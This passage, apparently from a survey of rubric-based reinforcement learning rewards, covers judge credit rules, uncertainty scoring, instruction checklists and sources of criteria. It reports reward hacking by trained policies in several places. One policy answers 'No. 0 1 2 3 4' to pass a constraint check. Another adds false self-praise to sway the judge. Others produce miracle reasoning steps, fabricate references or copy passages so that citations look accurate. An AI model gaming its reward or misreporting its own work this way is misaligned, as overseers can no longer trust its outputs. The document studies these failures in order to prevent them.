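Even a criterion that names a specific fact can fail if the judge gives credit for something that isn't in the answer. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric* (October 2026). In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

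One experiment tested whether judges give credit for a criterion that an answer doesn't meet. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 training answers that a judge had credited, deleting everything that met the credited criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

Their remedy is to ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion. Coverage measures whether the required information is present at all. Satisfaction measures whether it meets the requirement correctly, and support measures whether the allowed evidence backs it. The criterion receives the lowest of the three:

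$$\rho_k = \min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\; u_k^{\text{cov}},\; u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

Suppose a criterion requires the number of patients in a study, which was 120, and an answer says 210. The answer has full coverage because it states a number, but satisfaction and support are both zero, so it gets no credit. An answer that omits the number also gets no credit, but its coverage is zero, which distinguishes the omission from the error.

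The judge also scores the support for the answer as a whole, $U^{\text{sup}}$, including claims that no criterion covers. A quality score $Q$ is the lowest of its marks for relevance, coherence and concision. If $\bar{R}$ is the weighted rubric score, the reward from the rubric is

$$R = \min\left(\bar{R},\; U^{\text{sup}}\right)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

This could catch the false sentence about potassium in the bicarbonate example, but only if the judge gives the answer a support score below its rubric score of about 0.7. A support score of 0.5 would lower the minimum of the two to 0.5. If the judge gives 0.9 because nearly every other sentence is sound, the minimum stays at about 0.7 despite the false sentence. The judge may also have to rely on memory here, since its instructions let it use "reliable domain knowledge" as evidence when a task has no supplied source.

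MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a copy in which one important fact is different. It rewrites vague criteria and adjusts their weights during training. A small separate model takes a multiple-choice quiz using only the policy's answer, and its results add to the reward.

Fan and Yoon trained three small models on medical tasks and compared the results with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. On PubMedQA, where the model answers yes, no or maybe from a research abstract, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.4% for one model, from 70.0% to 76.8% for another and from 51.6% to 72.0% for the third. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, scores on the accuracy axis rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

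MetaRubric's advantage is much smaller against Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO without MetaRubric's additions. Dr. GRPO reached 76.4% on PubMedQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, and with the 4-billion-parameter model it scored slightly higher than MetaRubric on HealthBench (13.28 against 13.02). Removing MetaRubric's evidence checks lowered the smaller model's HealthBench score by 1.2 points, while freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2.

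Support checks therefore seem useful, but they account for only part of the improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance. The tests also measure accuracy on medical tasks rather than how often the models make false or unsupported claims.

### Credit for uncertainty

The stent answer shows why criteria about uncertainty are difficult. Saying that guidelines vary can be honest and useful, but it can also be used instead of answering the question.

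If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing never lowers the reward. Some rewards discourage guessing by giving credit for declining to answer. Amatya and colleagues describe one, KnowRL, which gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for an explicit refusal to guess. If a policy has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$. When $p$ is below two thirds, this is less than the 1 it would get by declining.

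Which model looks more truthful also depends on the score used. Cheng and colleagues asked models factual questions without search. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. By raw accuracy, o3 is slightly better, but it answered about 41% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 31% for GPT-5. That difference matters more to a user who would act on a wrong answer.

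A score based only on attempted questions has the opposite weakness, because a model could get a perfect score by answering one easy question and declining the rest. FActScore leaves out refusals, which presumably helped ChatGPT's result, since it declined to write 14.2% of the biographies while InstructGPT declined 0.5%.

Ideally a rubric would reward calibrated hedging, in which the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model says "probably" about a hundred claims, most but not all of them should be true. A judge can't measure calibration from one answer, but it can check whether a hedge concerns a specific point, whether the evidence leaves that point uncertain, and whether the answer still gives the available information.

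"The leaflet doesn't give the length of construction" meets all of these conditions, but a criterion that only asks the answer to "acknowledge uncertainty" might also reward "There are many views about the tower's history", which meets none of them. The author can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what the evidence doesn't cover and naming it in the criterion.

To catch evasive answers, FACTS Grounding has judges check whether an answer properly addresses the request before it can count as accurate. When a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the report but fails this check because it gives no reasons. The first version disqualified an answer only when all three judges agreed that it failed, and these disqualifications lowered scores by 1 to 5 points.

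Those judges weren't very good at the task. They agreed with the reference labels on 67% to 70% of 450 test answers, and always choosing the more common label would have achieved about 67%, based on the error rates that Jacovi and colleagues report. The check was meant to remove only the worst answers, and it probably can't do much more than that.

Sampling several answers during training can provide evidence of how reliably a model can answer a question, which a single answer can't. FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues examined, samples several answers to each training question and measures how consistent they are. A refusal is evasive if the model reliably gives the right answer, and reasonable if its answers are scattered. The reward therefore depends on an estimate of how reliably the model can answer the question. However, when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the method without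 one of its five stages, the trained model never refused a question.

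## Instruction following and consistent reasoning as criteria

An accurate, well-sourced answer is of little use if it ignores the user's instructions, for example by running to three pages when the user asked for three sentences. Rubrics therefore include criteria for following instructions and, in subjects such as mathematics, for consistent reasoning, although an answer can meet both kinds of criterion and still be false.

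### Constraints for programs and constraints for judges

A short program can check some instructions exactly, for example by counting words or searching for a required keyword. Other instructions need a judge, because no simple rule can determine whether a text sounds friendly or suits a five-year-old.

| Instruction | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Use exactly five exclamation marks | a program |
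| Include the word "dense" | a program |
| Write in the voice of a friendly dragon | a judge |
| Make the jokes suitable for a kindergarten class | a judge |
| Keep to the format I asked for three messages ago | a judge to decide whether the request still applies, then perhaps a program |

Language models are unreliable at counting, so it is better to check a criterion with a program where possible. But a reward made only of such checks does not measure the answer's quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model explained a topic well when given only that request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check.

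Training on these checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five small model configurations with program-checked rewards and tested them on IFBench, a benchmark of such constraints. On average, the share of prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a judge's rating of how well they answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

The proposed remedy, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate how likely an answer's text would be as a response to the same request without the constraints. An answer gets a small bonus if this likelihood is within a normal range, and no reward if it is above the range, because repetitive text can be artificially likely. Quality stayed at 4.59, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 34.6%.

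Skill at following checkable constraints also transfers poorly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints.

### Turning a prompt into a checklist

To cover both kinds of instruction, developers split a prompt into separate yes-or-no questions. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, show one written by an expert for a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks, a highland region of the United States. In shortened form, the checklist is:

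1. Does the answer recommend five to eight hikes in the Ozarks?
2. Does each have a bold, italic and underlined header?
3. Do one to three short paragraphs follow each header?
4. Are the hikes in order of time, shortest first?
5. Does each section end with the time?
6. Is the time in hours and minutes?
7. Has the answer replaced two trails from its previous message?

The answer in their example fails only the second question, because its headers are bold but not italic or underlined. Three of the seven questions concern hiking times, but an answer could pass all three with invented times if it put them in order and used the right format.

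A language model can write such a list directly from the prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a second method. In that method, four small models answer the prompt, and a larger model then lists the ways an answer could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers checked the lists for 50 prompts by hand and found the second method's list better for 56% of them and the direct method's better for 38%.

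Training with lists written directly from the prompt lowered the policy's average score on IFEval, an older benchmark of constraints that a program can check, from 77.3% to 76.9%. Training with the other lists raised it to 78.6%.

### Training on checklists

Viswanathan and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, or RLCF. They made checklists for 130,000 prompts from real conversations and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four steps:

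1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge ten times the policy's size scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each item. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the mean. If a program can check the item exactly, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score.
3. The item scores form a weighted average. The researchers keep the 40% of answer pairs that differ most on at least one item.
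4. The policy learns to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, using direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to GRPO.

They compared the result with training on the same judge's overall score, without a checklist, and with training on Skywork, a leading reward model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork reward model | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
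| IFEval (format constraints) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (mixed constraints) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that improved every score, although the reward model did better on general requests, and much better on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the plain judge is the most informative, because both methods used the same judge model. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the plain judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string of several languages, while the checklist judge gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled string 0.

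The checking program also gave the garbled string 100, so the program has to be used with the judge, and the judge with the checklist. On FollowBench, programs alone reached 73.6%, the judge alone 73.8% and the combination 75.3%. *VerIF* (2025) reports a larger benefit from combining them in a different training setup, with 84.5% on IFEval for both together, 76.2% without programs and 74.7% without the judge. But when Viswanathan and colleagues started from a model without instruction training, it scored higher on FollowBench without programs (55.3%) than with them (51.7%).

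In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight. The requirement, which does not cover factual correctness, is that an answer must address the request directly, stay on topic, and suit the context in tone.

### Answers that praise themselves

At Meta, He and colleagues built AdvancedIF, a benchmark for longer conversations. It has 1,645 conversations with checklists written by human experts. It covers prompts with at least six instructions, instructions from earlier messages, and rules that a developer sets in advance. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

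They trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, with the same strict rule, which gave an answer 1 if it met the whole checklist and 0 otherwise. They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. Maverick's pass rate rose from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF, but only from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval.

Early in the project, the policy learned to add remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to persuade the judge. Shan and Shao call this surface pattern matching, in which a policy repeats the rubric's language without meeting its criteria. If the answer breaks an instruction, such a remark is false, so the reward trained the policy to make a false claim.

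The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every checklist: the answer must be free of odd artefacts, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with a last sentence that isn't cut off. In one test, a user wanted number jokes for a kindergarten class. A policy trained without these criteria followed each joke with a note on which instructions it met, then repeated the set several times. A policy trained with them wrote five jokes and stopped.

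He and colleagues say this fully solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples rather than a count of artefacts. Another of their examples shows that the criteria don't ensure a correct count. A user wanted a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge kept recounting its exclamation marks and rewriting the invitation until the text broke off. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote a tidy invitation with ten exclamation marks, an error that a one-line program would have caught.

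The case for the strict reward is also less clear than the reported averages suggest. He et al. report an average of 58.1% for the strict reward, 53.6% for a reward equal to the share of criteria met, and 55.7% for a mixture. But the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8%, not the reported 55.7%, and the proportional reward did best on instructions from earlier messages, scoring 64.4% against 56.4% for the strict reward.

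### Reasoning that agrees with itself

Criteria for reasoning can cover whether the steps agree with each other, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether the conclusion is correct. Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three for 2 euros, and a customer wants to know what 12 pens cost.

| Reasoning | Do the steps agree? | Does the conclusion follow from the last step? | Is it correct? |
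|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pens are four packs. Four packs cost 8 euros. The answer is 8. | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 pens are six packs. Six packs cost 12 euros. The answer is 12. | yes | yes | no |
| 12 pens are four packs. Four packs cost 8 euros. The answer is 9. | yes | no | no |
| 12 pens are six packs. Four packs cost 8 euros. The answer is 8. | no | yes | yes |

A reward based only on the final answer would give the last solution full marks. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in competition mathematics. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to get the right answer, and had four annotators read its solutions.

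The annotators found six kinds of unsound solution that ended in a correct answer. Some generalized from a few cases, assumed something unproven or skipped a condition, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero. Others made an error that happened not to affect the answer, or got the right number by coincidence, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The last kind, which the researchers call Miracle Steps, jumps from confused working to the correct answer without deriving it.

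The model may have memorized some of these answers. When it had to answer without intermediate steps, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds. This is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it.

To reward the process instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. The example in its instructions gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating and verifying the necessary properties, and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. The criteria had to describe observable actions, such as writing down a formula correctly, avoid vague terms such as "rigor", and be fair to any valid method. A second small model, the Rubric Reward Model, learned to score solutions against these rubrics, and its score replaced the check on the final answer.

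The researchers then gave each trained policy 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, an American competition. The policy trained with the ordinary reward produced at least one correct and sound solution for 26.7% of problems, and the policy trained with the rubric reward did so for 62.6%. When only the answer had to be correct, the figures were about 58% and 84%. A policy's accuracy on a single attempt is much lower than these figures.

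Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and skipped conditions from 232 to 113. However, errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer, with more opportunities for mistakes. These counts leave out solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, so they exclude unsound reasoning that went undetected in rubric grading. Of the solutions that the Rubric Reward Model scored ten out of ten, 17.6% were unsound.

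Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the final solutions. Its judging seems fair, since it missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that human annotators marked unsound, and it wrongly rejected sound ones at about the same rate for both policies (17% and 16%). But Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of learning from a much stronger model.

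*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives separate scores for recommended steps, common mistakes, alternative methods and the final answer. This makes it easier to see which part of a solution earned the reward.

Outside mathematics, checking the logic is less useful, because the error may be in a fact rather than in the reasoning. An answer that starts from the wrong normal range for a blood test can follow valid logic to the wrong diagnosis, like the second solution in the pen example. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) warns that models trained by reinforcement learning can produce fluent, confident explanations that contain factual errors. A criterion for consistency would reward such an explanation, and a reader may find it more convincing than an obviously muddled one.

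### When an instruction conflicts with the facts

A user can decide an answer's length, form, tone and subject, but not what is true. If following an instruction would mean presenting something false as fact, factual correctness should take priority. The answer should still do as much of what the user asked as possible and explain what it couldn't do. Fiction and labelled guesses are acceptable, since neither presents a falsehood as fact. A user can also limit the answer to one document, because that only changes which evidence counts.

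Suppose a user asks for ten references on a narrow topic and only three exist. A checklist taken from the prompt might give 5 points for listing ten references, 3 for staying on the topic and 2 for the citation format. An honest answer with three references then gets 5 out of 10, while an answer that invents seven more gets 10 unless the judge looks them up.

Adding a criterion that every reference must exist, also worth 5 points, only ties the honest answer with the one that invents references, at 10 out of 15. Both would get 0 under the all-or-nothing reward that He and colleagues used. A better fix is to rewrite the first criterion so that an answer meets it by listing ten references, or by listing all that exist and saying there are no more. Only the honest answer then gets full marks under either formula.

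Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, tested a similar conflict. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to name ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, although the best-known work on most of these topics is in conference papers. With little or no reasoning before the answer, 75% of GPT-5.2's references and 66% of Gemini's broke the rule, mostly because they were real conference papers. With reasoning, the figures fell to 13% and 26%.

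But the models achieved this partly by falsifying references. Some were real conference papers with an invented journal (11–13%, according to Niimi), and others didn't exist (11–12%). Gemini's score for the authenticity of its references fell from 1.57 to 1.37 on a scale from 0 to 2, though GPT-5.2's rose slightly from 1.48 to 1.56. The prompt made honesty difficult because it required every field and allowed no explanation. The experiment also compared settings of finished models, so it doesn't show what training on instruction criteria would do.

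A false premise creates the same conflict. If a user asks for three reasons why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a checklist might require three reasons, and the correct reply, that it isn't visible, would fail. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible coding requests. Some answers pointed out a problem and then produced the code anyway. These made up 29% of the hallucinations from the three most reliable models, but only 4% of those from the two oldest. A criterion that only required the answer to mention the problem would give these answers credit, so the rubric also needs a criterion that penalizes inventing a solution.

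In the third kind of conflict, the user demands a confident answer that the evidence doesn't support. HealthBench puts medical safety ahead of the instruction, as in the headache conversation described earlier.

Most of the other rubrics don't settle whether instruction following or factual correctness should take priority when they conflict. He et al. avoided prompts that overlap with factuality, so their benchmark doesn't address the question. In RLCF, the judge gives 0 for a critical error relevant to the item it is scoring, but it ignores other aspects of the answer. Viswanathan et al. also tested UltraFeedback, an older method that averages separate ratings for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, so an answer can make up for being less truthful by following instructions better.

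### Whether instruction training changes accuracy

Neither of the two checklist studies measured factual accuracy. Viswanathan and colleagues used five benchmarks of instruction following and general preference, and He and colleagues used three benchmarks of instruction following. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, the ratings that fell were for how well answers addressed the request, and an answer may address a request poorly without making false claims. No study seems to have directly measured how training on instruction checklists affects factual correctness.

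The closest evidence is older and concerns whether documents in the prompt support a model's answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found that training LLaMA-7B on examples of instruction following made it less faithful to those documents. Training another small model to stay faithful to documents made it worse at following instructions. But both models learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward, and both are far weaker than current models.

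*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a trade-off between instruction following and factuality during reinforcement learning. But factuality in that paper means agreement with the facts in a moderation policy, so the result may not carry over to open-ended questions.

Other results suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve instruction following without harming reasoning, though they didn't test factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers only if they passed a factual check against retrieved sources. This cut the hallucination rate by 39.3% without making the models worse at following instructions. Researchers could test how training on instruction checklists affects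 factual accuracy by running the same kind of check on a policy before and after the training.

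## Who or what writes the criteria

A rubric can only reward or penalize what its author included. The author may be an expert, a language model given an expert's answer, or a language model given only the prompt. Some methods derive criteria by comparing better and worse answers, and some keep adding criteria during policy training.

A chemistry question from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) helps show the differences. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the usual answer is to bubble the gas through limewater, which turns milky. The criteria below are illustrative and don't come from a dataset.

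| Source | What the author works from | A criterion it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | experience of wrong answers | Does not claim that putting out a flame proves the gas is carbon dioxide |
| Model with a reference answer | one good answer | States that limewater turns milky |
| Model with only the prompt | the question | Describes a test and its expected result |
| Comparison of answers | a better answer and a worse one | Explains that calcium carbonate makes the limewater milky |
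| Revision during training | the policy's latest answers | Does not add unnecessary facts about the solubility of calcium carbonate |

Nitrogen also puts out a flame, and a chemistry teacher has probably marked that mistake many times. A model might also list that mistake, but nothing in the question or in a good answer would prompt it to.

### Experts

Sharma and colleagues had people write and review every criterion in ResearchRubrics. They avoided having experts check a model's drafts, because a reviewer who starts from a draft may adopt the draft's standard for a good answer.

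Writing criteria by hand is slow and expensive. For training, Rezaei and colleagues collected about 49,000 human-written criteria for 3,364 prompts. Under their guidelines, each criterion should test one thing, be objective and make sense on its own, and the whole list should cover the answer without overlaps. Automated collections can be far larger. *RubricHub* (2026) has about 110,000 prompts, and those in medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria each.

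Rezaei and colleagues also tested whether human-written rubrics work better for training than model-written ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same prompts separately with the human rubrics and with rubrics by o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. On held-out general prompts, the model trained with human rubrics scored 61.0 and the one trained with o3-mini's rubrics scored 58.8. On held-out science prompts, the scores were 39.2 and 37.1. But people also wrote the rubrics for these tests, under the same guidelines, which may have favored the model trained with human rubrics.

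AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, doesn't have that problem. Training with the human-written rubrics gave a win rate of 46.4%, against 39.5% with the model-written ones. After a correction for length, these fell to 28.0% and 28.2%, and the untrained model also scored 28.2%. Much of the human rubrics' apparent advantage on this benchmark therefore seems to come from longer answers.

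### A model with a reference answer

The most informative comparison of sources is in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues published in July 2025. They set four requirements for a rubric:

- It should reflect expert knowledge, including the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions that a correct answer needs.
- It should cover several dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety, and should include common or dangerous mistakes.
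- It should show which criteria matter most, so that factual correctness outweighs style.
- Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a judge can check it without specialist knowledge or outside information.

The last requirement moves the responsibility for the facts from the judge to the author of the criteria.

To meet the first requirement without hiring experts for every prompt, Gunjal and colleagues gave a model the question and a reference answer, and asked it for 7 to 20 weighted criteria. They then compared this approach with others on HealthBench, which has criteria written by physicians. They trained on 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt and was updated with GRPO, using the judge's scores.

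In the three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10, so these results concern the content of the criteria, not the weighted sum described earlier.

| What the policy trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, with no reward | 20.4% |
| A plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10 against the reference answer | 31.7% |
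| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points over the plain rating, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer raised the score by 12. The low score for imitation suggests that the reference answers were more useful for writing criteria than as texts to copy.

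Some of the smaller differences probably mean little. Even the weakest rubric condition scored only 0.3 points higher than grading against the reference, though the paper describes it as significantly better. Another run in the paper, apparently with the same setup as the best condition, scored 37.2%, compared with 35.9% for that condition. That gap is larger than the one between the human and model-written rubrics, so the two kinds of rubric appear to have done about equally well.

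Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less than whether it had a reference answer. Without references, policies trained with rubrics by GPT-4o scored 34.2%, compared with 32.7% for rubrics by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 31.9% for rubrics by the 7-billion-parameter one. All these scores come from a test that mostly measures whether answers include the required content, so they don't show whether the policies made fewer false claims.

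A single reference answer also reflects its author's habits and omissions. *RubricAtlas* (2026) instead collects the analyses that recur across many expert reports of the same type, so an analysis that one expert forgot can still enter the rubric if others included it.

### One rubric for every prompt

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each prompt did better than a generic rubric. The generic rubric had four equally weighted criteria: the answer contains correct information without errors or hallucinations, covers all essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. They attribute its worse results to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and how answers to it typically fail, which makes the reward misleading.

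The explanation is convincing for factual questions. In the bicarbonate example, a judge with the specific rubric looks for 150 mEq, while a judge with the generic one must already know the safe dose, so the generic rubric also violates the requirement that criteria be self-contained.

*RubricRAG* (2026) graded answers using rubrics at several levels of detail and found that criteria written by humans for the specific query were better at identifying the good answer in a pair.

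In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for a deep research agent. They trained the same starting model for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed reward: a general grading prompt, criteria a model wrote from memory, and criteria a model wrote after reading search results for the question. They compared the results on four benchmarks, including one on reviewing scientific literature.

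| Reward | Literature benchmark | Mean of the other three | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| General grading prompt | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Criteria written from memory | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Criteria written after a search | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

The criteria based on search results did best overall, but all of the improvement was on the literature benchmark, which resembles the training prompts in this experiment. On the other three benchmarks, every reward left the model slightly worse on average than before training, and searching first mainly made the decline smaller.

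### Researching the question first

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* takes the search much further. An agent first investigates the question over several rounds, using what it finds to choose its next search. It collects facts, constraints and common mistakes that would help someone grade an answer, but doesn't try to answer the question itself. A model then turns these notes into short criteria, each traceable to something the agent found.

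For a question about attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text, one criterion might require the answer to give at least two efficient methods. Another might forbid the false claim that the compute needed for standard attention grows as $n \log n$, rather than $n^2$, with text length $n$.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, varying only the source of the rubrics. In some runs the policy did the research and wrote the rubrics itself. The table averages scores on three benchmarks of research tasks and three multiple-choice exams.

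| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Exams |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The benchmarks' own criteria | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5, after research | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini, after research | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy itself, one round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy itself, three rounds | 49.4 | 73.0 |

On research tasks, criteria written by GPT-5 and Gemini did about as well as the benchmarks' own. The paper counts Gunjal and colleagues' two datasets among its expert-written sources, but models wrote those rubrics, so the comparison is not strictly between experts and models. It also doesn't include GPT-5 rubrics written without research, so it can't show how much the research contributed. The experiment with the *DR Tulu* model is better evidence of that, and the difference there was about one point.

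The self-written rubrics need no stronger model, but the process is unstable. When the researchers deliberately continued it with a 30-billion-parameter model, the model's score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down completely in the fifth. Each round had used a slightly distorted policy to write the next rubrics, so the distortions accumulated. Shan and Shao warn of this kind of feedback loop in any system where the rubric and the policy change together.

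A warning sign appeared one round before the collapse, when the share of rewards at 0 or close to 1 rose from 5.4% to 19.5%. The researchers propose stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value.

### Comparing better and worse answers

Another way to find criteria is to show a model two answers to the same prompt and ask why one is better. This can reveal qualities that nobody would list in advance. However, the methods differ in the form their criteria take.

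*OpenRubrics* (2025) uses two kinds of criteria. A "hard rule" comes from an explicit requirement in the prompt. A "principle" comes from a reason why the preferred answer is better, but the model has to restate that reason in general terms, and any criterion that mentions a concrete fact, name or event is invalid. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares a stronger model's answer with the policy's own and instead requires each criterion to contain every detail the judge needs.

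For the question about carbon dioxide, the first approach might produce the criterion "describes the expected observation", and the second might produce "states that limewater turns milky". The general criterion can't contain a wrong fact, but a judge who doesn't know the correct observation would accept an answer that says the limewater turns blue. The specific criterion seems more useful for factual correctness, provided that its facts are right.

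The choice of answers to compare also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues mathematically that errors in the reward do the most harm among the highest-scoring answers. Training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, so it soon stops producing poor answers. After that, confusing a good answer with an excellent one affects training much more than confusing two poor ones. The paper therefore proposes writing rubrics from high-quality answers that the policy didn't produce.

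*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) looks for a rubric's weaknesses more directly. A model writes an answer that would seem plausible to a casual reader but is worse than the good answer in at least one important way. If the rubric scores both equally, it has missed that difference. Of the methods that use comparison, this is probably the closest to how an examiner thinks up convincing wrong answers.

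Criteria written by comparing answers can only capture differences between them. If every available answer includes a safety warning, the comparison gives no reason to require one, and the resulting rubric would not penalize a later policy for dropping it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) therefore writes criteria from the prompt alone and keeps requirements that every answer meets or every answer misses.

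### Revising the criteria during training

A policy changes as it trains, and a rubric from before the training can't anticipate every habit it picks up. Rezaei and colleagues therefore add new criteria at every step. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works as follows:

1. It starts from an existing rubric, in their experiments a human-written one.
2. The current policy writes eight answers to the prompt, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
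3. For each of the eight pairs, o3-mini reads the two answers and the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. Its instructions tell it to look for what separates helpful answers from ones that game the system.
4. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

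This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% with fixed human rubrics to 55.0%. The length-corrected rate rose by less, from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may again explain part of the gain. Showing o3-mini one answer at a time instead of a pair gave a win rate of 48.1%, which suggests that comparing answers helps. Many of the new criteria rewarded evidence, practicality or clear organization.

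Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that an ideal reward includes every criterion that matters and that the actual rubric includes only some of them. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the ideal reward would push the policy, and $g_R$ the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

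The square root depends on the policy, not the rubric. The other factor, $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$, is the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding any missing criterion reduces the largest possible error. The argument assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover the harm from a wrong one.

Shao and colleagues combine revision with search. Their rubric starts with criteria based on search results, and these criteria stay in place throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and the sources they used, then adds positive criteria that reward useful information the rubric didn't yet include, and negative criteria that penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

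To limit the length of the list, the method deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same and, of the rest, keeps only those whose scores vary most. Adding criteria this way raised the average benchmark score by up to 2 points over the initial criteria alone, and the advantage grew as training went on.

The model that writes the criteria doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B, the model from which the policy was trained, wrote the criteria and judged the answers, the average rose from 53.9 to 58.3. With GPT-4.1 and its smaller version in those roles, it rose to 59.6. The design is meant to work because the model writing the criteria has retrieved documents and several answers to compare, which the policy lacked when it wrote its answer.

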